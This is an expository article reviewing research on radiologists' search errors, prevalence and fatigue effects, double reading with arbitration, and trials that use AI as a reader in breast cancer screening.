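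A found target may also occupy working memory or attention that the reader needs for the rest of the search. In laboratory searches for the letter T among L-shaped distractors, people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared once they had found it. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* links some misses to a brief lapse in attention, known to last from about 200 to 500 milliseconds after a person detects a target. A lapse that short could hardly explain why a radiologist misses something after looking at it for seconds. The memory explanation also fits poorly with the 2015 result, because readers short of mental resources should become less accurate, and those radiologists did not.

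A shifted threshold describes the 2015 result well, but it does not explain why finding a nodule should make a radiologist more reluctant to report something else. One possible explanation is expectation. In *Generalized "satisfaction of search"* (2010), Fleck, Samei and Mitroff ran ten experiments in which untrained people searched non-medical displays. The size of the effect depended on how common each type of target was, how many targets people expected, and pressure from rewards and time limits. The researchers concluded that the effect arises when people think a particular target is unlikely and need to work efficiently. Adamo and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first.

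The expectation that a breast contains only one tumour can be badly wrong. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) reports that 6–60% of breast cancers may have more than one focus in the breast. A radiologist who has found one tumour therefore has good reason to look for another.

No single explanation covers all of these results, so psychologists began to call the effect "subsequent search misses", which describes the error without assuming that satisfaction causes it. Radiologists have largely kept the older name. A threshold shift seems to be the best-supported explanation for recent chest X-ray reading, though early stopping could plausibly contribute when time is short. After correcting one error in a vision-language model's draft, a person might likewise become less ready to question a second doubtful statement, but none of these experiments tested people checking drafts.

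### When disease is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did. Laboratory searches often include a target in half of the displays. But in North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

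A reader who raises the threshold when disease is rare may be acting reasonably, because an ambiguous shadow is less likely to be cancer if few patients have cancer. Suppose that a reader with a separation of 2 considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the images are abnormal, the threshold that minimises expected harm gives a sensitivity of 98%, with false alarms on 54% of normal images. If only 1% are abnormal, the best threshold gives a sensitivity of 42%, with false alarms on about 1% of normal images. A screening programme that finds this sensitivity unacceptable must regard a missed cancer as much worse than nine false alarms.

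In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect occurs in real screening by using seeded cases, which are cases with a known answer placed among ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a seeded case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the women had cancer.

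The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that they or a colleague had missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in routine work and 27% in the laboratory. A higher threshold in routine work would lower the rate, but chance could also explain this difference.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and their decisions would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, so it is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. That is reasonable, but interruptions or a different pace could also have contributed. A fully matched experiment is hardly possible, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory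 test at real prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

Other studies partly support the prevalence effect. Readers detected a smaller share of blood clots in the lung and of wrist fractures when these were less common. Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work by Gur's group, in which prevalence did not change the area under radiologists' ROC curves but seemed to shift their confidence ratings. This again suggests that prevalence changes readers' thresholds rather than their skill.

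The threshold can move in either direction. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while non-expert doctors became more willing. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that when people don't know the prevalence beforehand, the direction can depend on whether they get feedback on their answer after each image.

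Low prevalence probably makes screening specialists miss more abnormalities, although the gap between 12% and 30% may overstate the effect. The same problem could affect people who check AI-written reports. If a supervisor tests reviewers on a batch in which half the reports contain an error, and then gives them ordinary work in which 1% do, the test may greatly overstate how many errors they will catch.

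### Case order and long sessions

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists have since reproduced this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many laboratory tasks. English breast screening seemed vulnerable to it because two readers usually examine each batch of mammograms in the same order, so both might be tired by the time they reach the last women in the batch.

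Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy for fading attention in the CO-OPS trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. If attention faded during a batch, opposite orders would leave at least one reader fresh for the women at each end. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, with 360 readers and a median batch of 35 women.

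Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Double reading found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was four extra cancers per 10,000 women, slightly below the five the trial was designed to detect. Recall rates and disagreements between readers were also almost identical. At 30 centres, the software did not hide the first reader's decision from the second, which might have masked a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the software hid it.

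The remedy probably failed because there was no decline to correct. In an analysis added after the trial, first readers were about as likely to detect cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first. But the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th woman, so they raised fewer false alarms.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the trial had not yet counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues addressed both limitations in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), using the trial's data and three years of follow-up. They found no significant change in sensitivity as readers examined up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Meanwhile, the share of women recalled for further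 tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. However, if the trend was steady, their confidence interval allows for a drop of up to a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer over 200 women.

The researchers suggest that readers raise their thresholds for recall during a session. English readers start with such low thresholds that a small rise mostly prevents recalls of women with minimal signs of cancer. Over the first 100 cases in a Norwegian programme, recalls of healthy women also fell by about 10 per 1,000, but cancer detection fell too, by about 0.2 per 1,000.

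The English readers were specialists who chose their own pace and breaks, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting them work uninterrupted for as long as they choose. Applying that advice to people checking a fixed quota of AI-written reports would be risky, because they may have less control over their pace and start with a different threshold.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

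Asking radiologists to talk while they read gave the most encouraging result. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, 20 observers read 58 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule and said aloud where they were directing their attention. After excluding reports that referred to the nodule, the researchers found no loss of accuracy for the real abnormalities. Adamo and colleagues suggest that speaking made readers search more deliberately.

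Checklists have done less well. An early version required readers to look away from the image, so in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, Berbaum's group had 20 radiologists follow a spoken one instead. An added nodule still made them substantially more reluctant to report other abnormalities. A checklist can direct radiologists to every part of the chest, but it doesn't tell them how suspicious a shadow must look before they report it, which may be why it didn't prevent this reluctance.

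Structured reports, which have a fixed heading for each part of the body, are based on a similar idea. Taylor recommends them as a checklist but cites no experiment showing that they reduce satisfaction of search. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends surveying the whole image before concentrating on the main lesion. Both practices are sensible and take little effort, but the result for spoken checklists is a reason not to rely on either.

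Technical aids have not reliably helped either. Adamo and colleagues report that injected contrast dye, which makes some abnormalities stand out, increased satisfaction of search errors, possibly by drawing attention away from low-contrast areas. In one experiment, software that marked suspicious areas made no difference to these errors. Such software can also lead readers to overlook abnormalities it leaves unmarked.

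The closest thing to a test of a forced second look is a laboratory experiment in which people searched for letters. The researchers ended each search as soon as people found the first target, then showed the same display again shortly afterward with that target removed. People found the remaining target as often as if it had been the only one from the start. In an ordinary second look, however, the first abnormality would stay in view. Adamo and colleagues list hiding marked abnormalities among the ideas that still need research.

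*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether adding fake targets to a simulated screening task would reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. People found more targets, but in the second experiment their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. The extra targets had made people more willing to report a target, but no better at telling targets from normal displays.

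## Second readers and arbitration

In 1947, Weber relayed the suggestion that two people read every tuberculosis film. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that European breast screening programmes now do this with mammograms, while in the United States a single radiologist usually reads them. In *double reading*, two readers assess the same image, with or without seeing each other's decision. They sometimes disagree, so a programme needs a rule for turning two readings into one decision.

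### Rules for combining two readings

The most cautious rule is to recall a woman if either reader wants to. This catches every cancer that at least one reader flags, but it also keeps both readers' false alarms. A programme could instead recall a woman only if both readers want to, which removes many false alarms but misses every cancer that only one of them flagged. In *arbitration*, a third reader or a panel decides the cases on which the two readers disagree. Its sensitivity and specificity fall between those of the other two rules, because the arbitrator normally sees only those cases.

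How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of cancers and their misses are independent, both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see, so real readers tend to have *correlated errors*, which means that they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If each reader misses a share *m* of cancers, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

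*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If the two readers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both readers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of cancers. Out of 100 cancers, the second reader catches 8 of the 20 that the first reader missed, instead of the 16 expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

The table below extends the example to false alarms. Each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the arbitrator is as accurate on disputed cases as the readers are overall.

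| Rule | Sensitivity, independent errors | Specificity, independent errors | Sensitivity, correlation 0.5 | Specificity, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Recall if either reader wants to | 96% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Recall only if both want to | 64% | 99.8% | 72% | 97% |
| Arbitration | 90% | 99.3% | 85% | 97% |

Arbitration gives higher sensitivity and specificity than a single reader, even with correlated errors. The assumption about the arbitrator is generous, though, because disputed cases are probably harder than average. If the arbitrator tossed a coin, sensitivity and specificity would fall back to 80% and 95%, the same as for a single reader.

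### Double reading in England

Taylor-Phillips's group measured the effect of the second reader in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), using a year of records on 805,206 women from the CO-OPS trial. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but after arbitration it was 4.08%. The second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the programme found. Double reading with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women than the first reader's decisions alone would have.

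That comparison may not show what would happen if the programme dropped the second reader. In *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, Yee quotes the researchers' warning that a single reader might not perform like the first member of a team. A first reader who knows that a colleague will also look might search less hard or flag doubtful cases more freely.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 women from the same trial whose readers could not see each other's decisions. Its counts can be used to compare all the rules on the same women. In the table below, "with cancer" means that a woman was diagnosed at that screening, before the next one, or at the next one.

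| Rule | Women recalled | With cancer | No recorded cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 20,563 (5.1%) | 3,513 | 17,050 |
| Either reader | 26,929 (6.7%) | 3,931 | 22,998 |
| Both readers | 12,667 (3.2%) | 3,251 | 9,416 |
| Arbitration | 15,979 (4.0%) | at least 3,539 | at most 12,440 |

The last row is a bound because Quinn and colleagues do not report arbitrated decisions separately for women with and without cancer. The programme diagnosed 3,539 cancers at that screening, so it must have recalled at least that many women with the disease. Arbitration therefore did no worse than the first reader at detecting cancer and avoided at least 4,600 false alarms.

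The same counts show that the readers' errors were correlated. Neither reader recalled 2,925 of the 6,856 women with cancer, whereas independent readers with the same miss rates would both have missed about 1,550. Some of this excess is misleading, because the programme found 2,504 of the cancers only at the next screening, about three years later, and many of these were probably invisible or absent the first time. If we assume that neither reader had flagged any of those 2,504 and exclude them, both readers missed 421 cancers, compared with about 130 expected by chance. The correlation between their misses is then 0.46, close to the 0.5 in the invented example.

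The two readers also shared false alarms. Both recalled the same 9,416 women with no recorded cancer, compared with about 660 if their errors had been independent. Two readers can agree because a harmless abnormality looks suspicious to both.

### Which cancers the second reader adds

The cancers that only the second reader flagged were, on average, smaller and less aggressive. About 31% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the cancers the first reader flagged. The invasive cancers averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the first reader's, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Yee reports that 32% were of the lowest grade, meaning the cells looked least abnormal, compared with 25% of the first reader's.

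Norwegian data show a similar pattern. In *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009), which covers 1,033,870 screenings, tiny calcium deposits were the only visible sign in 25% of the cancers that one of the two readers had scored as negative, compared with 18% of those that both readers had flagged.

Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the person. Small, low-grade tumours and DCIS are the most likely to be overdiagnosed, because some grow so slowly that the woman would die of something else first. But when the English figures for DCIS and invasive disease are combined, low-grade disease was only modestly more common among the second reader's extra cancers (about 28%) than among the first reader's cancers (21%). Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and the purpose of screening is to find dangerous tumours while they are small. These data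 can't show how many women benefited, since doctors treat nearly everyone they diagnose.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in 99,013 Dutch screening mammograms, the second reader added 82 cancers to the first reader's 616, along with 530 false alarms. Recalling every woman whom either reader flags therefore produces about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, and is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule would be harder to justify in England, where second readers flagged about 18 extra women for each extra cancer that the programme confirmed, compared with 7.5 in the Dutch study.

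### Hiding the first reader's decision

A second reader who can see the first reader's decision may be swayed by it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* tested this with records of 1,119,191 women from the CO-OPS trial. The software hid the first reader's decision from the second for 34% of the women. The trial also supplied the two English datasets above, so these studies are not independent of one another.

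Readers disagreed about 3.57% of women when the software hid the first reader's decision from the second, and 3.37% when it did not. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed 39% of the time without seeing that decision and 33% when able to see it. When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Second readers seem to have gone along with some doubtful recalls, but there was little sign that a colleague's all-clear made them overlook cancers.

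When the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, the case skips arbitration. After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.96% of women when the software hid the first reader's decision and 4.16% when it did not. It found cancer in 0.88% and 0.86% respectively, a difference that chance could explain. Hiding the decision may prevent about 20 recalls per 10,000 women without any clear loss of detection.

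The true effect of hiding the first reader's decision may be smaller, because centres chose whether to hide it. Second readers recalled 0.45 percentage points fewer women when the software hid the first decision, but first readers in the same group also recalled 0.26 points fewer. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, so some of the gap probably reflects differences in staff or patients. The recall result held up within six centres that used both arrangements, which makes it more convincing. The researchers recommend hiding the first decision wherever arbitration follows.

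Hiding the first reader's decision increases recalls instead when the programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites a Dutch study of this rule, in which hiding the decision raised sensitivity from 76% to 83% but also the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. Each extra disagreement led directly to a recall because there was no arbitrator to dismiss it.

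### When double reading pays outside screening

A hospital scan usually comes from a patient with symptoms, and its report covers many findings, so the benefit of a second reading is harder to count than in screening. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* covers 46 studies from outside screening and reports discrepancy rates of 0.4–22%. The lowest rate comes from specialists who re-read 1,081 emergency head CT scans and found four clinically significant errors. The highest comes from a children's hospital that re-read images sent from elsewhere and had a major disagreement with more than one report in five. Where a final diagnosis was available, the hospital's reading was more accurate in 90% of cases.

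A high discrepancy rate doesn't guarantee much benefit to patients. In one study of abdominal scans after injuries, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, above the review's summary range, but care changed in only 2.3% of cases. At that rate, a department would have to re-read about 43 scans to change one patient's care. In a study of virtual colonoscopy by CT, adding a second reader raised the cancers found from 11 to 12 and the false positives from 5 to 10.

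How readers work together also seems to matter. In a study of lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays, single readers had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92%. When two readers worked independently and an X-ray counted as positive if either called it positive, sensitivity rose to 46% and specificity fell to 87%. Two readers who looked together and reached a consensus had a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 92%, little better than a single reader.

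Readers' experience affects how often they disagree. A hospital service in Dundee double-reads the mammograms of women with symptoms. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (2024), in *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting*, found disagreements in under 1% of 4,654 mammograms read by an experienced team and 2.5% of 3,738 read by a less experienced one. In the experienced team's year, recalls after arbitration led to only four cancer diagnoses from 4,654 second readings.

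The systematic review recommends reserving double reading for high-risk types of examination, which seems right. It also found that specialists often changed reports. In one of its studies, the first readers recognised 74% of the cancerous nodules on chest CT scans of patients with bowel cancer, while a chest specialist recognised 92%. If the second reader is that much better, it may be best for a hospital to send the scan straight to the specialist and skip the first reading.

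### Pooling more than two opinions

Having more than two readers might help further. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 101 American radiologists' independent readings of 182 mammograms to simulate groups of up to 15 radiologists. On average, a single radiologist detected 76% of cancers and raised false alarms on 34% of the women without cancer. The researchers tried a simple majority vote and a "quorum" rule, which recalls a woman if the share of radiologists in favour reaches a set level.

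Adjusting the quorum could let five radiologists either reach a sensitivity of 86% with no more false alarms than one radiologist, or cut false alarms to 23% of healthy women while catching as many cancers as one radiologist. Groups larger than nine gained little more.

These gains are useful but well short of what independent errors would allow. If five readers had the same average accuracy but fully independent errors, their majority vote could have a sensitivity of 91%, with false alarms on 21% of healthy women. Both improvements would be larger than either of those the real groups achieved. Radiologists find many of the same mammograms difficult, and extra votes do little to help detect a cancer that most of them would miss. AI models may also share errors, in which case agreement among several models would be less reassuring than if their errors were independent.

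Wolf and colleagues found that groups outperformed even their best member on average, but this depends on who is in the group. Suppose three readers make independent errors, and one is right 90% of the time and the others 80%. A majority vote is right 93% of the time, more often than the best reader. If the other two are right only 70% of the time, the vote is right 87% of the time, and the group would do better to follow its best member, because two weaker readers can outvote a stronger one.

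Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) tested this condition on images of the lower spine in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists had read 300 X-rays, and another 14 had read sets of 100 magnetic resonance images. The researchers scored each reader by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for one who does no better than chance. For each group of three readers, they used 70% of the images to identify the best reader and the rest to compare that reader with the group's majority vote. The majority vote beat the best reader only when the members' scores differed by less than about 0.17 on average.

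The vote did beat the average member's score in every simulated group, so pooling is a reasonable default when nobody knows who is best. For the magnetic resonance images, however, the reference standard was the opinion of two experts, with a third to settle disagreements, so a vote that matched it may partly have reflected what readers tend to agree on. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* reports that the same institute's earlier work on breast and skin cancer, which covered over 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, also found that groups needed members of similar accuracy.

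In arbitration, the third reader can vote independently or review the dispute. The systematic review describes a 1978 experiment with 100 chest X-rays in which a third radiologist read the disputed images without knowing what the dispute was about. This was the most effective of the methods compared and reduced errors by 37%. In a face-to-face meeting, readers can point out what a colleague overlooked, but a confident or senior member can also sway the rest.

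### What arbitration leaves unsettled

Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, found that single arbitrators recalled 27% to 50% of the cases sent to them, depending on the study, while consensus panels recalled 31% to 66%. Some of the spread arises because programmes send different cases, but arbitrators also differ in their thresholds for recall. The review found no evidence that panels miss fewer cancers than single arbitrators, although some centres prefer panels for that reason.

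Later diagnoses provide a partial check on these decisions. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years. In Norway, if either radiologist sees anything suspicious, the two discuss the case and call in a third if they can't agree. Of the 30,242 women dismissed after these discussions, 117 had an interval cancer, or 3.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both radiologists had initially scored as negative. The dismissed women were also more likely to have a cancer found at their next screening, so the initial suspicion was still associated with higher risk after it had been overruled.

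Most dismissals were probably right, and some of the later cancers may have been new tumours elsewhere in the breast or on the other side. In *Does arbitration work?*, Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021) counted only cancers on the same side. They found 13 by the end of the next screening round among 829 cases that arbitrators at a British hospital trust had returned to routine screening. Colleagues who reviewed the original mammograms classified only one of the 13 as showing even minimal signs of cancer.

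Arbitration also determines which cases get further tests, because a woman whose case is dismissed may have none until her next screening. Hackney and colleagues describe one study that had no follow-up for 58% of the cases its arbitrator dismissed. If a developer used arbitrated decisions as the reference standard, any cancers among the dismissed cases would be labeled normal, and an AI model that correctly flagged them would be scored as wrong.

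English programmes partly guard against this by checking the arbitrators. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* calls for an annual review of each arbitrator's results and for regular audits that include interval cancers. Many disputes about chest X-rays, such as whether there is slight edema, have no later finding like an interval cancer to show who was right. An arbitrator can decide what goes in the report, but the image remains contested, so anyone who later uses it to test a model needs the original readings as well as the final decision.

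## Using AI as one of the readers in breast screening

Breast screening is the best available test of how people and AI can share the work of reading images, because cancers found later reveal many of the misses. When a woman is diagnosed with cancer between screenings (an interval cancer) or at her next screening, researchers can go back to the original images and check whether a human or AI reader had flagged her.

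### Three ways to divide the reading

AI can sort mammograms before anyone reads them. It gives each one a risk score and sends those with high scores to two radiologists and the rest to one. A person still looks at every mammogram, and only people can recall a woman for more tests.

AI can also replace the second reader. One radiologist and the software each decide whether to recall the woman, and arbitrators settle their disagreements.

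The most drastic option is to let AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, while two radiologists read the rest. The table shows what would happen to a mammogram with a faint cancer under each arrangement.

| | If the AI score is low | If the AI score is high |
|---|---|---|
| AI sorts cases | One radiologist can still catch it | Two radiologists can catch it |
| AI replaces the second reader | One radiologist can still flag it, and arbitrators then decide | Arbitrators look at it even if the radiologist saw nothing |
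| AI clears low-risk cases | Nobody looks at it | Two radiologists can catch it |

### The Swedish trial

The largest completed randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested sorting on 105,934 Swedish women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

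The program also showed the radiologists the score of every examination. After a first look, they could turn on marks around suspicious areas if the score was 8 or higher. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the comparison group. The detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval, 9% to 51%). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the comparison group's 109,692.

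Studies elsewhere had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after a programme introduced AI, and the false alarm rate fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the readers may account for part of these gains.

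### Why the 12% reduction is unproven

Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have done harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

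The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, and some coverage treated this as an established benefit. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) both credited AI with the reduction.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, accepting some risk of harm in return for less work. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end was just below 1.20, but the interval is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

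The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* rightly calls the reduction non-significant. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction at these rates.

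The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (*p* = 0.031), but it doesn't prove the reduction in interval cancers either. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise comes from the extra detections. Some of these cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, or never.

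The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on this. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. But radiologists using AI also found 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with six in the other group, and they found no more low-grade DCIS than the other group did. If AI mainly led to earlier diagnoses, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening.

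In *'A second set of eyes'*, Lång told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Nobody has yet measured deaths directly, and *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that there is no direct evidence that AI in screening improves survival. The MASAI result is still valuable because radiologists in this programme did 44% fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers.

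A trial in England may provide a more precise answer. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial, launched in November, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. English women wait three years between screenings, so interval cancers are more common there, at about 2.9 per 1,000. At that rate, two groups of about 350,000 could detect a 12% reduction, though researchers would still have to wait for the interval cancers to appear.

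### Separating the sorting from the marks

The Swedish radiologists likely found more cancers because they saw a score on every examination and marks on some, or because the mix of cases on each worklist changed. Sorting alone can hardly explain the gain, since it took the second reader away from more than 90% of the mammograms and so removed a chance to notice a cancer.

That change was probably very large. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the figure was 87% in MASAI, about one woman in 13 on the double-reading list had a cancer for the radiologists to find, compared with one in 1,100 on the single-reading list. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the higher rate of cancer on the double-reading list may itself have made radiologists more alert. Hernström's group intended this effect and wanted the scores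 to create a "beneficial bias", making readers more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of the rest.

In an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did their initial reading without the AI result and saw it only if the case went to a consensus meeting, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The gain was 4%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%, compared with 29% in MASAI.

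The contrast suggests that visible scores and marks accounted for much of the effect in MASAI. However, the two studies also used different software, which Hernström and colleagues mention as another possible explanation. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* treats sorting, second reading and visible marks as three separate ways of using AI, but MASAI combined sorting with marks. A trial could separate their effects by assigning some women to sorting without marks and others to marks without sorting.

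Hospitals can also choose the cutoff for double reading. A hospital in Linköping uses the same software but has two radiologists read every mammogram scored 8 or higher, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. With 30% of mammograms read twice, the hospital saves about 35% of readings, compared with 45% if only the top 10% were read twice. In return, a second radiologist sees many more mammograms of intermediate risk.

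### Letting AI clear mammograms alone

The Spanish AITIC trial compared standard double reading with a strategy in which AI cleared low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. It applied both strategies to the same 31,301 women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy excluded two-thirds of examinations from human reading. RT Medical's *AITIC Study Confirms AI Readiness for Routine Breast Screening* reports a 15% gain in cancer detection. This gain must come from the AI-supported reading of the remaining third, or from chance, because clearing mammograms unread cannot add detections.

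Because radiologists also read every mammogram in the standard way, the researchers could identify cancers that radiologists had caught in mammograms AI had cleared. Cancers that both strategies missed will appear only with follow-up.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a simulation of sorting on 30,724 Norwegian examinations. Sorting cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Giving every mammogram one reader instead of two would cut readings by only 50%, so a 70% cut means many mammograms would have no human reader. The simulation could not include any effect of AI on radiologists' judgement, so it isolates the effect of sorting better than MASAI does.

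### Replacing the second reader in England

Two companion papers published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026 tested a Google system on mammograms from England's National Health Service (NHS). In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared the system's readings of mammograms from 115,973 women with those of the original first readers. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. The AI flagged 54% of the women with cancer, and the first readers flagged 44%. The false alarm rate was 5.7% for the AI and 4.8% for the first readers.

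The AI also flagged 25% of the interval cancers, although it marked the exact spot in only 58% of these. Replacing the second reader with AI would have raised cancer detection before arbitration by about 18%.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested whether this gain would remain after arbitration. For 45,602 women at two London centres, they paired the first reader's original decision with either the second reader's decision or the AI's. Under the centres' rules, 8,732 cases needed arbitration. Twenty-two accredited readers arbitrated in pairs, using the current and earlier mammograms and the human readers' opinions. Where AI had replaced the second reader, they also saw the boxes it had drawn around suspicious areas.

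| Share flagged | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

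Before arbitration, one human reader and AI together flagged about 70 more women with cancer than two human readers did. After arbitration, the difference was about nine. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without. This result met the researchers' test for non-inferiority but did not show earlier detection.

The top row also shows how much arbitrators vary. The original screening had found all 352 of those cancers, but the new arbitrators dismissed about 26 of them even when both readers were human. The new decisions could not affect any patient, which may have made the arbitrators less careful.

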